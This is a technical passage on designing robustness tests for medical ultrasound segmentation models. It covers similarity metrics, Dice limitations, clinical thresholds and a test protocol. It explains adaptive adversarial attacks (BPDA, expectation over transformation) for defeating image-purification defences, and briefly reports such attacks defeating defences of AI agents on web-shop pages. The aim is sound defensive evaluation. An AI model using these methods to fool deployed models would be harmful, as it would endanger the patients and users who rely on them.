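Another weakness of the comparison between networks is that Radhachandran and colleagues trained the new networks with blur, artificial speckle and contrast changes, the same three types of corruption as in the test. They attribute the networks' stability to learning global structure, but training on similar images could explain part of it. They acknowledge that the test omits shadows and movement, and plan to try different scanner settings.

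When preparing training images, they stretch the grey scale so that the 2nd percentile of brightness becomes black and the 98th becomes white. This could be useful elsewhere because it largely cancels changes in gain and dynamic range, though it would not cancel brightness that varies with depth. If a clinical model uses such a step, a tester should change the settings before it, because changes made afterwards would produce images that the model would never receive in clinical use.

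Poor data preparation can undermine a noise test, as it did in a 2026 experiment on two breast ultrasound classifiers. The experiment used the BUSI dataset, which supplies lesion masks with its scans. It treated scans and masks as separate samples before dividing them into training and test sets, so a scan could be in the training set while its mask was in the test set.

The stronger classifier was about 91% accurate on clean samples and lost about 32 percentage points under the heaviest Poisson (shot) noise. The weaker one started at 72% and lost about 26 points under Gaussian noise. Speckle noise reduced accuracy less, although severe speckle still made the classifiers miss more cancers. These figures combine results for scans and for black-and-white drawings of lesions, so they do not show how well either classifier performs on noisy scans. Poisson noise also has no direct counterpart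 in ultrasound.

In the same experiment, training on noisy samples raised the weaker classifier's accuracy under severe Gaussian noise from about 46% to 72%, but made it less useful because it detected fewer malignant cases.

### Do realistic distortions make better training images?

Developers can also use distortions for augmentation, varying the training images so that a model learns to ignore the variation. Tupper and Gagné compared four ultrasound-specific distortions with ten generic ones on seven classification and seven segmentation tasks. They trained 30 models for each combination of distortion and task.

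The realistic distortions did not help segmentation on average. The table shows the average relative change in Dice compared with no augmentation.

| Distortion | Average change in Dice |
|---|---|
| Brightness (best of the generic distortions) | +2.0% |
| Shadow | −0.2% |
| Haze | −0.3% |
| Speckle reduction | −0.8% |
| Depth attenuation | −1.4% |
| Gaussian noise (generic) | −5.0% |

The generic distortions were not reliably better either. Contrast changes and horizontal flips also lowered the average slightly, and most of the loss from Gaussian noise came from one task, outlining liver masses, where Dice fell by 40%. Two tasks had baseline Dice scores of only 0.30 and 0.35. One of them was heart segmentation, for which Budathoki and Dhakal reported 0.90 on clean images, so poorly trained models or a scoring problem may have affected the averages.

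On the Stanford thyroid images that Dietrich and McShannon also used, augmentation changed the Dice score only slightly. The score was 0.779 without augmentation, 0.786 with depth attenuation and 0.790 with brightness changes. Shadows made no difference, while haze and speckle reduction each lowered the score to 0.774.

All four ultrasound distortions improved classification on average, by 1.5% to 4.1%, but rotation, zoom and random cropping each improved it by more than 5%. Depth attenuation improved recognition of fatty liver by 8.7%, the most of all 14 distortions. That fits the liver attack, in which changing the attenuation compensation helped alter diagnoses.

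The distortions may have helped little because they are only loosely realistic. The simulated depth attenuation multiplies the finished pixels by a factor that falls with distance from the probe. At a typical setting, the factor is 0.47 halfway down the image. On a 60 dB display, a pixel there at level 200 loses the equivalent of 25 dB, while one at level 50 loses 6 dB. Real attenuation would weaken both echoes by about the same number of decibels if the sound had passed through similar tissue.

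The artificial shadow is a soft dark patch at a random position. A real shadow starts behind an object that blocks sound and follows the scan lines downwards, while the patch fades out below its centre. The haze formula adds to the grey levels directly, so it brightens tissue too much relative to a cyst. Speckle reduction uses a filter that averages nearby pixels of similar brightness. This is closer to what a vendor's software might do, but the image has already been through whatever filter the scanner applied.

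Di Salvo and colleagues tested augmentation on corrupted images, which measures robustness more directly than testing on ordinary ones. They compared their own medical corruptions with RandAugment, a standard set of generic distortions. The table shows the gain in AUC, in percentage points, over training without augmentation.

| Training images | Breast ultrasound | Average of 12 collections |
|---|---|---|
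| RandAugment | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical corruptions, but not the category used in the test | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Medical corruptions, including those used in the test | 12.7 | 9.2 |

Most of the average advantage disappeared when training did not include the category of corruption used in the test. A small advantage remained for breast ultrasound, but it could be due to chance because the training set had only 546 images.

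Tupper and Gagné tested on ordinary images, so their distortions might still help when a hospital changes its scanner or settings. Byra and colleagues suggested training on images rebuilt from RF data with different settings. This would reproduce changes in attenuation compensation and dynamic range without the errors that come from editing finished pixels, but they did not test whether it makes a model more robust.

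## How should the visibility of a change and the harm of a wrong outline be measured?

The thyroid study's speckle attack changed the images more than its Fourier-phase attack did, as measured by both L2 and L-infinity norms. But the images from the speckle attack had a higher SSIM (0.94 against 0.82), and testers usually take a higher SSIM to mean that a change is harder to see. The rankings differ mainly because SSIM is averaged over the whole image, and the speckle attack concentrated its changes in a small part of it. Averaging can also be misleading when measuring the harm of a wrong outline, because mean Dice can hide the errors that matter to a patient.

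### How SSIM works

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed SSIM to compare the local pattern of two images instead of their individual pixels:

1. Slide an 11 × 11 pixel window over both images, giving the most weight to its centre.
2. In each window, calculate the mean brightness μ and standard deviation σ of each image, and the covariance σₓᵧ between them.
3. Combine these values into a local score.
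4. Average the local scores over all windows.

The local score is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

The terms with μ compare brightness, and those with σ compare contrast and pattern. The constants C₁ and C₂, which are 6.5 and 58.5 on a scale of 255 grey levels, keep the score stable where an image is very dark or flat.

Wang and colleagues did not fit SSIM to human ratings, and they call the values behind the constants "somewhat arbitrary". They tested SSIM on 344 compressed versions of 29 photographs, which viewers, most of them male college students, had rated for quality. SSIM predicted the ratings better than the other measures in the comparison, but the test covered only compression, which has little in common with speckle.

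They also altered one photograph in several ways, each with a root-mean-square change of about 14.5 grey levels. A uniform shift in brightness scored 0.99, while blur scored 0.71. This tolerance of brightness shifts suits ultrasound, where a shift of that size is an ordinary 3.4 dB gain adjustment on a 60 dB display. But the tolerance disappears in dark areas. If the average grey level inside a cyst rises from 5 to 19.5, the brightness part of the score falls to 0.49.

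### How averaging hides a change at the edge

A rough calculation resolves most of the thyroid puzzle. Suppose the tissue has a texture with standard deviation s, and an attack adds unrelated noise with standard deviation n. The covariance stays at s², but the variance of the altered image rises to s² + n². If the average brightness does not change, the local score is

SSIM ≈ (2s² + C₂) / (2s² + n² + C₂)

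The Fourier-phase attack typically changed pixels by five grey levels. If that noise covered the image evenly, an SSIM of 0.82 implies that the image's own texture varies by about 5.2 grey levels, which is plausible for a shrunken ultrasound image. The table assumes the same texture for the speckle attack.

| Noise | Typical change where it falls | SSIM there | SSIM of whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
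| Fourier-phase attack, spread evenly | 5 levels | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Speckle attack, if spread evenly | 6 levels | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Speckle attack, within a tenth of the image | 19 levels | 0.25 | 0.92 |

Concentrating the noise raises the average because every untouched window scores 1, and a noisy window's score can fall by little more than 1, however strong the noise. The calculated 0.92 is close to the reported 0.94, which noise confined to 7.5% of the image would give.

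Dark areas probably widen the gap, because the speckle attack barely changes them while Fourier-phase noise affects the whole image. In a dark area with no texture, five levels of noise lower the local score to 0.70.

An image can therefore have an SSIM of 0.94 and still be severely changed where a radiologist would look to judge a nodule's margin. Wang and colleagues weighted all windows equally, but they note that users can give regions different weights. In a segmentation test, SSIM for a band around the true outline would be more informative than SSIM for the whole image.

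An attacker can also optimise SSIM directly. Wang and colleagues started with a noisy photograph that scored 0.30 and, by rearranging the error without changing its mean square, could raise the score to 0.93 or lower it to −0.54. If a tester uses SSIM as the perturbation budget, a good search will find changes that are more visible than their SSIM scores indicate.

### LPIPS depends on photographs twice

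Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the internal responses of a neural network to two images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, define it as

d = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖ wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − ŷ₀ₗ) ‖²

At each position in layer l, the network produces a list of feature values for each image. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, giving ŷ for one image and ŷ₀ for the other. It subtracts one list from the other, multiplies each feature's difference by a weight w, and squares and adds the results. It averages these sums over the H × W positions in the layer and adds the averages across layers. Lower values mean the images are more similar, and zero means no difference.

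The features usually come from a network trained to classify photographs, and the weights come from human judgements of photographs. Zhang and colleagues showed online workers a 64 × 64 patch and two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. Their full dataset contains 484,000 judgements and covers distortions such as blur, noise, warping and the artefacts of image-processing networks. Workers spent about three seconds on each comparison.

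Zhang and colleagues scored each measure by the share of human judgements it matched. Guessing would give 50%, and people matched one another 73.9% of the time. Three classification networks reached 67% to 69% before anyone fitted the weights. SSIM reached 63.1% and plain L2 distance reached 63.2%. So even for photographs, SSIM was no better than the L2 norm at predicting which of two changes people would consider smaller.

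LPIPS also averages over positions, so it does not solve the problem of a change at the boundary. It may also be less reliable for speckle. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, one deep network tended to rate correlated noise as a smaller change than SSIM did. The speckle attack smooths its noise, so LPIPS might rate it as subtle because of how the network processes photographs, whether or not a radiologist would notice it.

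### Similarity scores built for ultrasound

A network trained on ultrasound could replace the one trained on photographs. *UltraPIPS* (Grutman and Ilovitsh, 2026) compared 11 networks for this purpose, along with SSIM and L2 distance. Five of the networks were trained on general images, three on mixed medical images and three on ultrasound alone.

Grutman and Ilovitsh took heart ultrasound images from two public datasets and changed the depth, sector width, rotation or position of the view in increasing steps. A generator filled in any missing parts. A segmentation model called UltraSam then outlined two heart chambers in each version, guided by a box around the correct region. They used rank correlation to measure how closely each similarity score tracked UltraSam's Dice coefficient. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement in order, and 0 means none.

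The best ultrasound networks reached only 0.37, and AlexNet, which was trained on photographs, matched them. The ultrasound networks did significantly better as a group than the photographic ones, but this does not show that a tester needs an ultrasound network.

The type of change mattered much more. For AlexNet, the correlation on the two datasets was 0.67 and 0.57 for rotation but 0.04 and 0.13 for depth. Grutman and Ilovitsh explain that UltraSam had trained on images from both datasets, so slightly smaller heart chambers still resembled those in its training images. Changing the depth therefore altered the image without making the outline much worse.

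A second experiment gives more support to ultrasound networks. Grutman and Ilovitsh trained small networks to reproduce 3D scans of ovaries and prostates, using each similarity score as part of the training goal. On the ovary scans, the average SSIM was 0.70 with scores based on ultrasound networks and 0.45 with scores based on photographic ones. In an example image, scores based on photographic and general medical networks led to bent tissue or distorted shadows. This is a reason to doubt that those scores adequately penalise changes to anatomy, although poor reproduction could also mean that a score is hard to optimise.

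Neither experiment involved human readers, and a measure of visibility should not be judged by how well it tracks Dice. Adversarial perturbations are of interest because the model fails while a person sees little difference. A score that followed model errors perfectly would rate every successful attack as a large change, so none could count as subtle. Grutman and Ilovitsh acknowledge that model performance is only a proxy for visual perception.

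Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Robust Ultrasound Quality Metrics via an Ultrasound Foundation Model*, built two scores on TinyUSFM, a small general-purpose ultrasound network. One score, uLPIPS, compares an altered image with its original. To test it, they applied eight distortions, including noise, blur, haze and shadows, to thyroid and kidney images, and adjusted each distortion to produce the same root-mean-square change. They then checked whether uLPIPS ranked the distortions in the same order as the drop in Dice score did.

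uLPIPS matched that order better than LPIPS with VGG, a photographic network. On thyroid images, for example, VGG-based LPIPS rated Gaussian noise as worse than haze or an artificial shadow, although those two did more harm to the outline. This shows that a photographic score can undervalue changes typical of ultrasound, but like *UltraPIPS* it uses model errors as the standard.

The distortions were also much larger than those in the thyroid attacks. Huang and colleagues used peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR) of 20 to 25 dB, where a lower value means more change. This corresponds to typical changes of 14 to 26 grey levels over the whole image, whereas the speckle attack's change of six grey levels corresponds to about 33 dB. The rankings became harder to compare as the changes got smaller, so the results cannot be assumed to hold for attacks this small.

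The other score, NRQ, needs no original image, which matches the clinical situation better because a radiologist normally sees only the altered image. NRQ learns what clean ultrasound patches look like for each organ, then scores overlapping patches of a new image. It averages only the worst 15%, which should keep undamaged areas from masking a damaged one. But the patches measure 224 × 224 pixels and start 112 pixels apart, so only one fits into a 256 × 256 network input without padding, and the worst-patch rule would have no effect there. An 802 × 1054 original has room for 48 patches.

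NRQ is the only one of these ultrasound scores that has been compared directly with human judgments. Clinicians saw pairs of images with different distortions but equal PSNR and chose the more clinically acceptable one. NRQ agreed with their choice on 72.8% of 540 pairs (95% confidence interval 69% to 76%). This result is useful for judging image quality, but the clinicians were choosing between two degraded images, not trying to detect a subtle attack, and none of the images were adversarial.

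### What a blinded reader study would add

A reader study could establish that radiologists would miss a change, which no similarity score can do. The same-or-different test by Zhang and colleagues is a good starting point. Each person saw an original patch for one second and, after a blank gap of a quarter of a second, a second patch. They then had to say whether the two were the same.

The controls are as important as the altered images. Each person saw 40 control pairs, of which 32 were identical and eight contained obvious noise. People called 70.4% of the control pairs the same, although 80% were identical, so they must have called at least 12% of the identical pairs different. If radiologists flagged 30% of attacked ultrasound images, we could interpret that figure only by comparing it with the rate at which they flagged unaltered ones.

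Radiologists should also view images one at a time, without the original, for as long as they would in practice. A change that is obvious side by side may go unnoticed in a single image because it could be ordinary grain. Testing only a few images leaves the detection rate uncertain. If a reader noticed the change in none of 31 altered images, the true detection rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence.

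Readers can assess whether a change alters the diagnosis, as well as whether it is visible. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attack changed a clinician's diagnosis. The clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of altered images in a test for one condition, partly collapsed lung tissue, but for only 73.8% in a test with many diseases. The method resembles Prompt2Perturb but targets X-ray classifiers, so the results are not direct evidence about ultrasound.

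In the remaining 26.2%, the clinician's reading changed, even though the altered X-rays had an average SSIM of 0.91 across both tasks. High similarity therefore does not guarantee an unchanged reading. A classifier that also changed its answer in these cases may have responded correctly to the new image. Pal and colleagues call for readings by several radiologists and a formal analysis of their agreement. Repeated readings of unaltered images would also show how often an interpretation changes without any attack.

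Radiologists could outline the original and altered images on separate days, without knowing which is which. The model has failed if its outline changes and theirs doesn't. If both change, the attack has altered the visible evidence.

### What mean Dice leaves out

Even with a reliable reference mask, Dice depends heavily on lesion size. If a model draws the outline of a round nodule 1 mm inside the reference edge all the way round, Dice is 0.78 for a nodule 10 mm across and 0.95 for one 40 mm across. A test set with many small nodules will therefore give a lower mean Dice than one with large nodules, even if the model makes the same error in millimetres.

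Dice also gives equal weight to missed tissue and wrongly marked tissue. A defence can recover missed tissue but wrongly mark other tissue, leaving the score almost unchanged, as denoising did in the thyroid study. Precision and recall show this trade-off, but averaging them across patients can hide missed tissue in some patients and wrongly marked tissue in others.

The mean loss in Dice does not show how the damage is distributed across images. An attack could lower Dice by 0.10 on each of 31 images for one model, while for another it leaves 27 images unchanged and lowers Dice by 0.78 on the other four. Both models have a mean loss of about 0.10, but the second has failed badly for four patients. The largest loss in the thyroid study was 0.78, so the example is plausible. A tester should report the whole distribution, or at least the worst tenth and the share of images on which the model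 misses the nodule.

### Boundary distance and disagreement between experts

Boundary distance, measured in millimetres, avoids much of the dependence on size. In the example above, the distance is 1 mm for both nodules. Keeping the sign helps, with negative values where the model's outline lies inside the reference and positive values where it lies outside. The sign distinguishes a shrunken outline, which has a negative average, from one that has slipped sideways, which has positive values on one side and negative values on the other. The usual Hausdorff distance discards the sign.

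The distance between two outlines can't be measured if an attack erases the predicted mask completely. Leaving out such images would remove the worst failures from the average and make the model look more robust than it is, so a tester has to count them separately.

Distance and Dice are hard to interpret without knowing how much experts' outlines differ. The thyroid data include only one reference mask per frame, drawn by radiologists with three to ten years of experience in reading thyroid ultrasound. With a single mask, it is impossible to tell whether a model's Dice of 0.76 on clean images reflects mistakes or is partly due to the model placing a vague edge where another radiologist would put it.

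If several experts have independently outlined the same images, a tester could treat the usual distance between their outlines as a tolerance. The tolerance should be in millimetres, because a single Dice threshold would be lenient for large nodules and strict for small ones. The tester could also compare the mask produced under attack with every expert outline and use the closest match. Otherwise, an attack optimized against one radiologist's mask could count as a success for moving the edge to where another radiologist drew it.

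Errors within the same tolerance can affect a measurement differently. If experts differ by 1 mm in both directions at different points, much of the disagreement cancels when someone measures the diameter. But an attack that moves the whole edge inwards by 1 mm shortens the diameter by 2 mm. The average signed distance would distinguish the two cases.

### When an outline changes the advice on biopsy

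A two-millimetre error in measuring a thyroid nodule can change whether a biopsy is recommended. The American College of Radiology's system, ACR TI-RADS, assigns nodules to categories TR1 to TR5 by their appearance on ultrasound. Stony Brook Medicine's *ACR TI-RADS* chart and Radiopaedia's *ACR Thyroid Imaging Reporting and Data System (ACR TI-RADS)* both say that the system recommends a needle biopsy from 25 mm for TR3, 15 mm for TR4 and 10 mm for TR5, and follow-up scans from 15, 10 and 5 mm respectively.

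The table applies the TR4 thresholds to round nodules. It assumes that software takes the diameter from the mask and that the two circles share a centre, except in the last row.

| True diameter | Outlined diameter | Dice | Correct advice | Advice from the outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 mm | 14 mm | 0.87 | Biopsy | Follow-up |
| 16 mm | 18.3 mm | 0.87 | Biopsy | Biopsy |
| 14 mm | 16 mm | 0.87 | Follow-up | Biopsy |
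| 40 mm | 28 mm | 0.66 | Biopsy | Biopsy |
| 16 mm | 16 mm, shifted by 4 mm | 0.69 | Biopsy | Biopsy |

For two circles with the same centre, Dice is 2d²/(d² + D²), where d is the smaller diameter and D the larger. The first row gives 2 · 14²/(14² + 16²) = 0.87, and the fourth gives 2 · 28²/(28² + 40²) = 0.66. The outline in the fourth row leaves the advice unchanged despite its much lower Dice, while the one in the first row postpones a biopsy. The first three rows have the same Dice but include a missed biopsy, a harmless error and an unnecessary biopsy.

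The harm of a measurement error also depends on the nodule's category. Measuring a 16 mm nodule as 14 mm removes the recommendation for follow-up scans if the nodule is TR3, but changes nothing if it is TR5, because both sizes exceed the 10 mm threshold.

An outline error that doesn't change today's advice can still mislead at the next visit. According to Empendium's *Risk of thyroid malignancy and biopsy indications*, growth justifies a repeat biopsy when it exceeds 20% and 2 mm in two dimensions, or 50% in volume. If software records a 40 mm nodule as 28 mm and measures it correctly a year later, the nodule appears to have grown by 43% in diameter and 192% in volume. An apparent increase from 14 to 16 mm would just miss both criteria, at 14% in diameter and 49% in volume.

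These consequences depend on the guideline. The 2014 British guidelines do not use nodule size as a criterion for this type of biopsy, but the American Thyroid Association's do (Moorthy, 2026, *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules*). The same wrong outline could therefore change the advice in one country but not in another. Radiologists also check measurements and consider the patient's history, so a crossed threshold shows only that harm is possible.

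A tester can report how often an attack changes the recommended action, but that figure depends on how many nodules are near a size threshold. An attack that shortens every diameter by 12.5% changes the biopsy advice for TR4 nodules only if they measure between 15 and 17.1 mm. A small test set may contain few of these, so the tester should also report the size errors.

### Errors from frame to frame

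The thyroid test clips have about 90 frames each, but Dietrich and McShannon attacked only one frame per clip and did not assess consistency between frames. In practice, someone who sees the outline jump from one frame to the next may reject it, or software may combine measurements from many frames.

The effect of one bad frame depends on how the software combines measurements from different frames. If it reports the largest diameter, one outline that is too big can raise the result, while one that is too small does no damage as long as another frame near the middle is correct. Using the median would limit the effect of both errors. Attacking a single frame is therefore a poor test of a system that measures the whole clip.

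Geometry can show when a sudden change in the outline is an error. If the probe moves a third of a millimetre per frame across a spherical nodule 16 mm wide, the true diameter stays above 15.4 mm in the 13 frames nearest the centre. An outline that shrinks by 2 mm between two of those frames must therefore be wrong. However, consistency does not prove accuracy, because a model that misses the nodule in every frame is also consistent.

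In heart ultrasound, errors in different frames can combine into a wrong clinical number. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, expels with each beat:

Ejection fraction = (full volume − emptied volume) / full volume

One standard method estimates each volume from a single view as V = 8A²/(3πL), where A is the outlined area and L is the length of the chamber. Because the area is squared, an outline with 10% too much area makes the volume 21% too large if the length is correct.

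A ventricle that holds 120 ml when full and 66 ml after contraction has an ejection fraction of 45%. If a model outlines the full ventricle correctly but marks 10% too much area after contraction, the 66 ml volume is measured as 80 ml and the ejection fraction falls to 33%. Cardiologists commonly class 40% or less as reduced, so the error moves the patient into that category. If the model marks 10% too much area in both frames, the errors cancel and the ejection fraction stays at 45%. Yet mean Dice is higher in the harmful case, at 0.98, than when both frames are wrong, at 0.95.

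## How should a robustness test of a clinical segmentation model be designed?

The protocol below fixes the attack, its size and the patients in advance, because a tester who chooses them after seeing some results can make almost any model look safe or unsafe. Nobody has yet tried the whole protocol, which combines established practice from computer vision and statistics with inferences from the ultrasound evidence.

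| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| State who could change the image, what they know and at which stage they act | Established, except for the stage |
| Run several strong generic attacks and keep the worst result for each patient | Established |
| Run ultrasound-specific attacks at equal norm, then at equal visibility | Inference |
| Run random noise of equal size with an equal number of tries | Noise is an established control; equal tries are an inference |
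| Vary scanner settings within the clinic's range | Inference from small experiments |
| Repeat the test on other architectures, scanners and sites | Established for accuracy, inference for attacks |
| Attack every defence with knowledge of how it works | Established |
| Calculate the number of patients needed, and do not count frames as patients | Established |
| Report each patient's worst case and the errors in clinical measurements | Worst cases are established; clinical measurements are an inference |

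### Who could change the image, and where?

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends stating whether the attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and training data, and whether the attacker can query it. It also objects to artificial limits on computation, such as allowing fewer than several thousand attack steps. The same objection applies to the thyroid study's limit of 500 queries, unless a real service enforces a similar limit. Reporting Dice after 500, 5,000 and 50,000 queries would show how much the limit matters.

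Anyone testing an ultrasound model should also state the stage at which the change happens. Searching for the worst pixel pattern is suitable for testing against an attacker who edits a stored file. The tester should vary the settings to study an operator's adjustments, and simulate the fault to study a damaged probe cable.

The stage also determines the image's resolution. Dietrich and McShannon attacked images of 256 × 256 pixels, but someone with access to a hospital archive would edit the 802 × 1054 original. The software would then shrink the image, which could remove much of the fine noise. L2 norms are also not directly comparable between the two resolutions. The speckle attack's norm of 5.9 would become about 21 if every pixel of the larger image changed by the same typical amount.

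A complete robustness claim is specific enough for another team to try to refute it. An example is "If someone who knows the model changes the 256 × 256 input by an L2 norm of at most 3, mean Dice stays above 0.70, and the biopsy advice changes for fewer than 5% of patients."

### Attacks and controls

Generic attacks give every team a common reference, provided the attacks are strong. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* ran ten attacks on each image, with a budget of 8/255, against 22 models trained to resist attack. Under these attacks, models trained on an even mix of clean and attacked photographs classified at most about 0.5% of pixels correctly, although such models had appeared meaningfully robust in earlier tests. No single attack was the strongest against every model.

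The tester should score each patient using the attack that lowers Dice most for that patient, rather than using the attack with the lowest average Dice for everyone. Suppose attack A lowers Dice to 0.2 for one patient and 0.8 for another, while attack B does the reverse. Each attack averages 0.5, but an attacker who can choose between them for each patient gets 0.2 for both.

Ultrasound-specific attacks come next, and the comparison with generic attacks has to be fair. This could work as follows:

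1. Choose several L2 norms, such as 1.5, 3 and 6.
2. Let every attack search for the most harmful change at each norm.
3. Run a blinded reader study to find out how often radiologists notice each type of change.
4. Compare Dice between attacks at equal norm, then at equal rates of detection.

If the speckle attack does more damage at equal norm, the model is more sensitive to that pattern. If it does more damage only at equal visibility, its advantage is that people are less likely to notice it.

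The test also needs the random-noise control that the thyroid study lacked. Suppose random noise lowers a patient's Dice score to 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between draws. If the scores are normally distributed, the worst of 500 draws will average about 0.64. An attack that reached 0.64 after 500 tries would therefore be no more effective than random noise given the same number of tries.

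### Settings, models and sites

To test robustness to scanner settings, the tester can apply combinations that a department has actually used, before the model's own image processing. This avoids images that no operator would have saved. The average Dice across these combinations estimates everyday reliability, and the lowest Dice estimates the worst case. The test works best with RF data, as does the fatty-liver attack by Byra and colleagues.

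A hospital testing one product needs only that product, but a claim about ultrasound models in general requires tests on several architectures, because results can differ greatly between them. When Pal and colleagues attacked classifiers that detect partly collapsed lung tissue on X-rays, PGD lowered the AUC of one network, DenseNet, from 0.79 to 0.45, but that of another, ResNet, only from 0.76 to 0.75. Yet when the task covered many diseases, PGD lowered a ResNet's AUC from 0.78 to 0.50, so testing ResNet on the first task alone would have been misleading about how robust ResNets are.

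Kumar and Blaivas argue that accuracy across devices should be a primary goal of validation, because machines from different vendors produce systematically different speckle. They recommend using data from several centres and vendors, including handheld devices, and recording the scanner, probe and preset. Extending their advice to adversarial tests is an inference from the same differences in speckle. An attack that imitates one scanner's speckle may be weaker or more visible on images from another.

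### When is the test of a defence fair?

A fair test attacks the whole system with the defence switched on. A simple example shows why. Imagine a row of pixels in which the model's score responds to a change of one grey level as follows:

- In the left half, the response alternates between +1.5 and −0.5 from pixel to pixel.
- In the right half, it alternates between +0.5 and −1.5.

An attacker who is allowed to change each pixel by eight levels raises the pixels with a positive response and lowers the others, which changes the score by an average of 8 per pixel.

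A blur that gives each pixel half of its own value and a quarter of each neighbour's seems to be a perfect defence, because +8 in the middle of the pattern becomes 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 and the attack disappears. But an attacker who knows about the blur can raise the whole left half by eight levels and lower the whole right half by eight. The blur hardly affects these broad changes, which shift the score by about 4 per pixel, so the defence only halves the damage that the unfair test suggests it removes.

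A random shift can look protective for the same reason. If the software randomly shifts the image by zero or one pixel, the alternating pattern raises the score half the time and lowers it the other half, so its average effect is zero. The broad pattern still changes the score by about 4.

Published defences have failed in this way. One defence randomly resizes and pads photographs before classification, much as the thyroid study's randomised preprocessing resizes and blurs scans. Its inventors' strongest attack left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and they called an attack that accounted for many more of the random choices "computationally impossible". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports such an attack. It reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though an attempt counted as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

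More recently, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents on web-shop pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker ignored it and 8.3% when the attacker took it into account. With added Gaussian noise as the defence, the corresponding figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two types of attack do not overlap under either defence.

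#### Building the attack

Two techniques from the 2018 work handle most simple defences. One, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), is used when a defence includes a step without a useful gradient, such as JPEG compression. The attacker runs the step as normal but calculates the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. This works when the processed image stays close to the input. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), averaging filters, Gaussian blur and JPEG compression keep the image close to the input, but defences that redraw it with a diffusion model do so much less.

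For a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random versions t₁ to tₙ of the processing, a technique called expectation over transformation:

∇L(x) ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇L(tᵢ(x))

A change then has to work for most versions of the processing, so the attack cannot depend on one lucky alignment.

An attacker could use both techniques against the thyroid defences. Gradients pass through Gaussian blur, and the attacker can use BPDA for the median filter. For the stochastic ensemble, the attacker could target the plain average of the probability maps, which is simpler than the weighted vote, and then check the result against the real defence. An attacker without access to gradients can send each candidate image to the defended model several times and average the Dice scores.

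A robustness test needs an adaptive attack that suits the defence, so reusing a known one may not be enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 published defences, nearly all of which had already faced adaptive attacks. They broke every one, usually with a simpler attack than the original evaluation had used. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each has to fit its defence. They also warn against losses that can rise without making the attack more successful, as plain cross-entropy can in segmentation.

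Approximate gradients remain a problem when testing more complex defences. DiffPure adds noise to a photograph, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the attack. In its original test, accuracy was 70.64% under attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed exact gradients without running out of memory by saving each intermediate image and recalculating the steps between them. Accuracy fell to 45.69%, or 42.75% when they averaged 50 runs of the defence for each image.

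Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If a tester stops as soon as the random defence fails once, that failure may have been bad luck. One attack was originally reported to leave a model with this type of defence 46.88% accurate. When Du and colleagues re-evaluated the attack with 50 runs per image, accuracy was 61.57%, although differences in the test images may explain part of the gap. A tester should therefore finish the search, save the altered image and score it on fresh random draws.

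#### Signs of a weak attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists results that suggest an attack is not working properly:

- An attack with one step does more harm than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does more harm than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient search misses.
- A larger budget does not increase the damage.
- The attack fails on some images even when it may change them without limit.

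The last check is easy to run on a segmentation model. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace the scan with a blank image, so Dice should fall to about zero. If it doesn't, the attack needs fixing.

In the X-ray experiment, the one-step FGSM attack did more damage than the many-step PGD attack, which is one of the other signs. FGSM lowered the AUC of the ResNet that detected collapsed lung tissue to 0.73, while PGD lowered it only to 0.75. FGSM's images looked much less like the originals, so it may have had a larger budget. If it did not, the ResNet's apparent robustness probably reflects a poorly tuned attack.

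### What does randomised smoothing guarantee?

Even if ten attacks fail, an eleventh might succeed. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, applied it to medical images:

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
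2. Remove most of the noise with a diffusion model and segment every copy.
3. At each pixel, find the label that wins the most votes and estimate a cautious lower limit, p, for its true share of the votes.
4. Keep the label if p is at least 0.75. Otherwise, abstain at that pixel.

With high statistical confidence, no change to the original image can alter a kept label if the change has an L2 norm below

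R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.67, so for p = 0.75, noise with σ = 0.25 gives a certified radius of 0.17, and noise with σ = 1 gives a radius of 0.67.

Segmentation is harder to certify than classification because the guarantee has to hold at thousands of pixels at once. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) identifies two obstacles: a single uncertain pixel can spoil the guarantee for the whole image, and making many statistical claims raises the chance that one is false. Letting the model abstain on uncertain pixels, as *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also describes, avoids the first obstacle. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that the simple approach needs too many noisy copies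 of the image.

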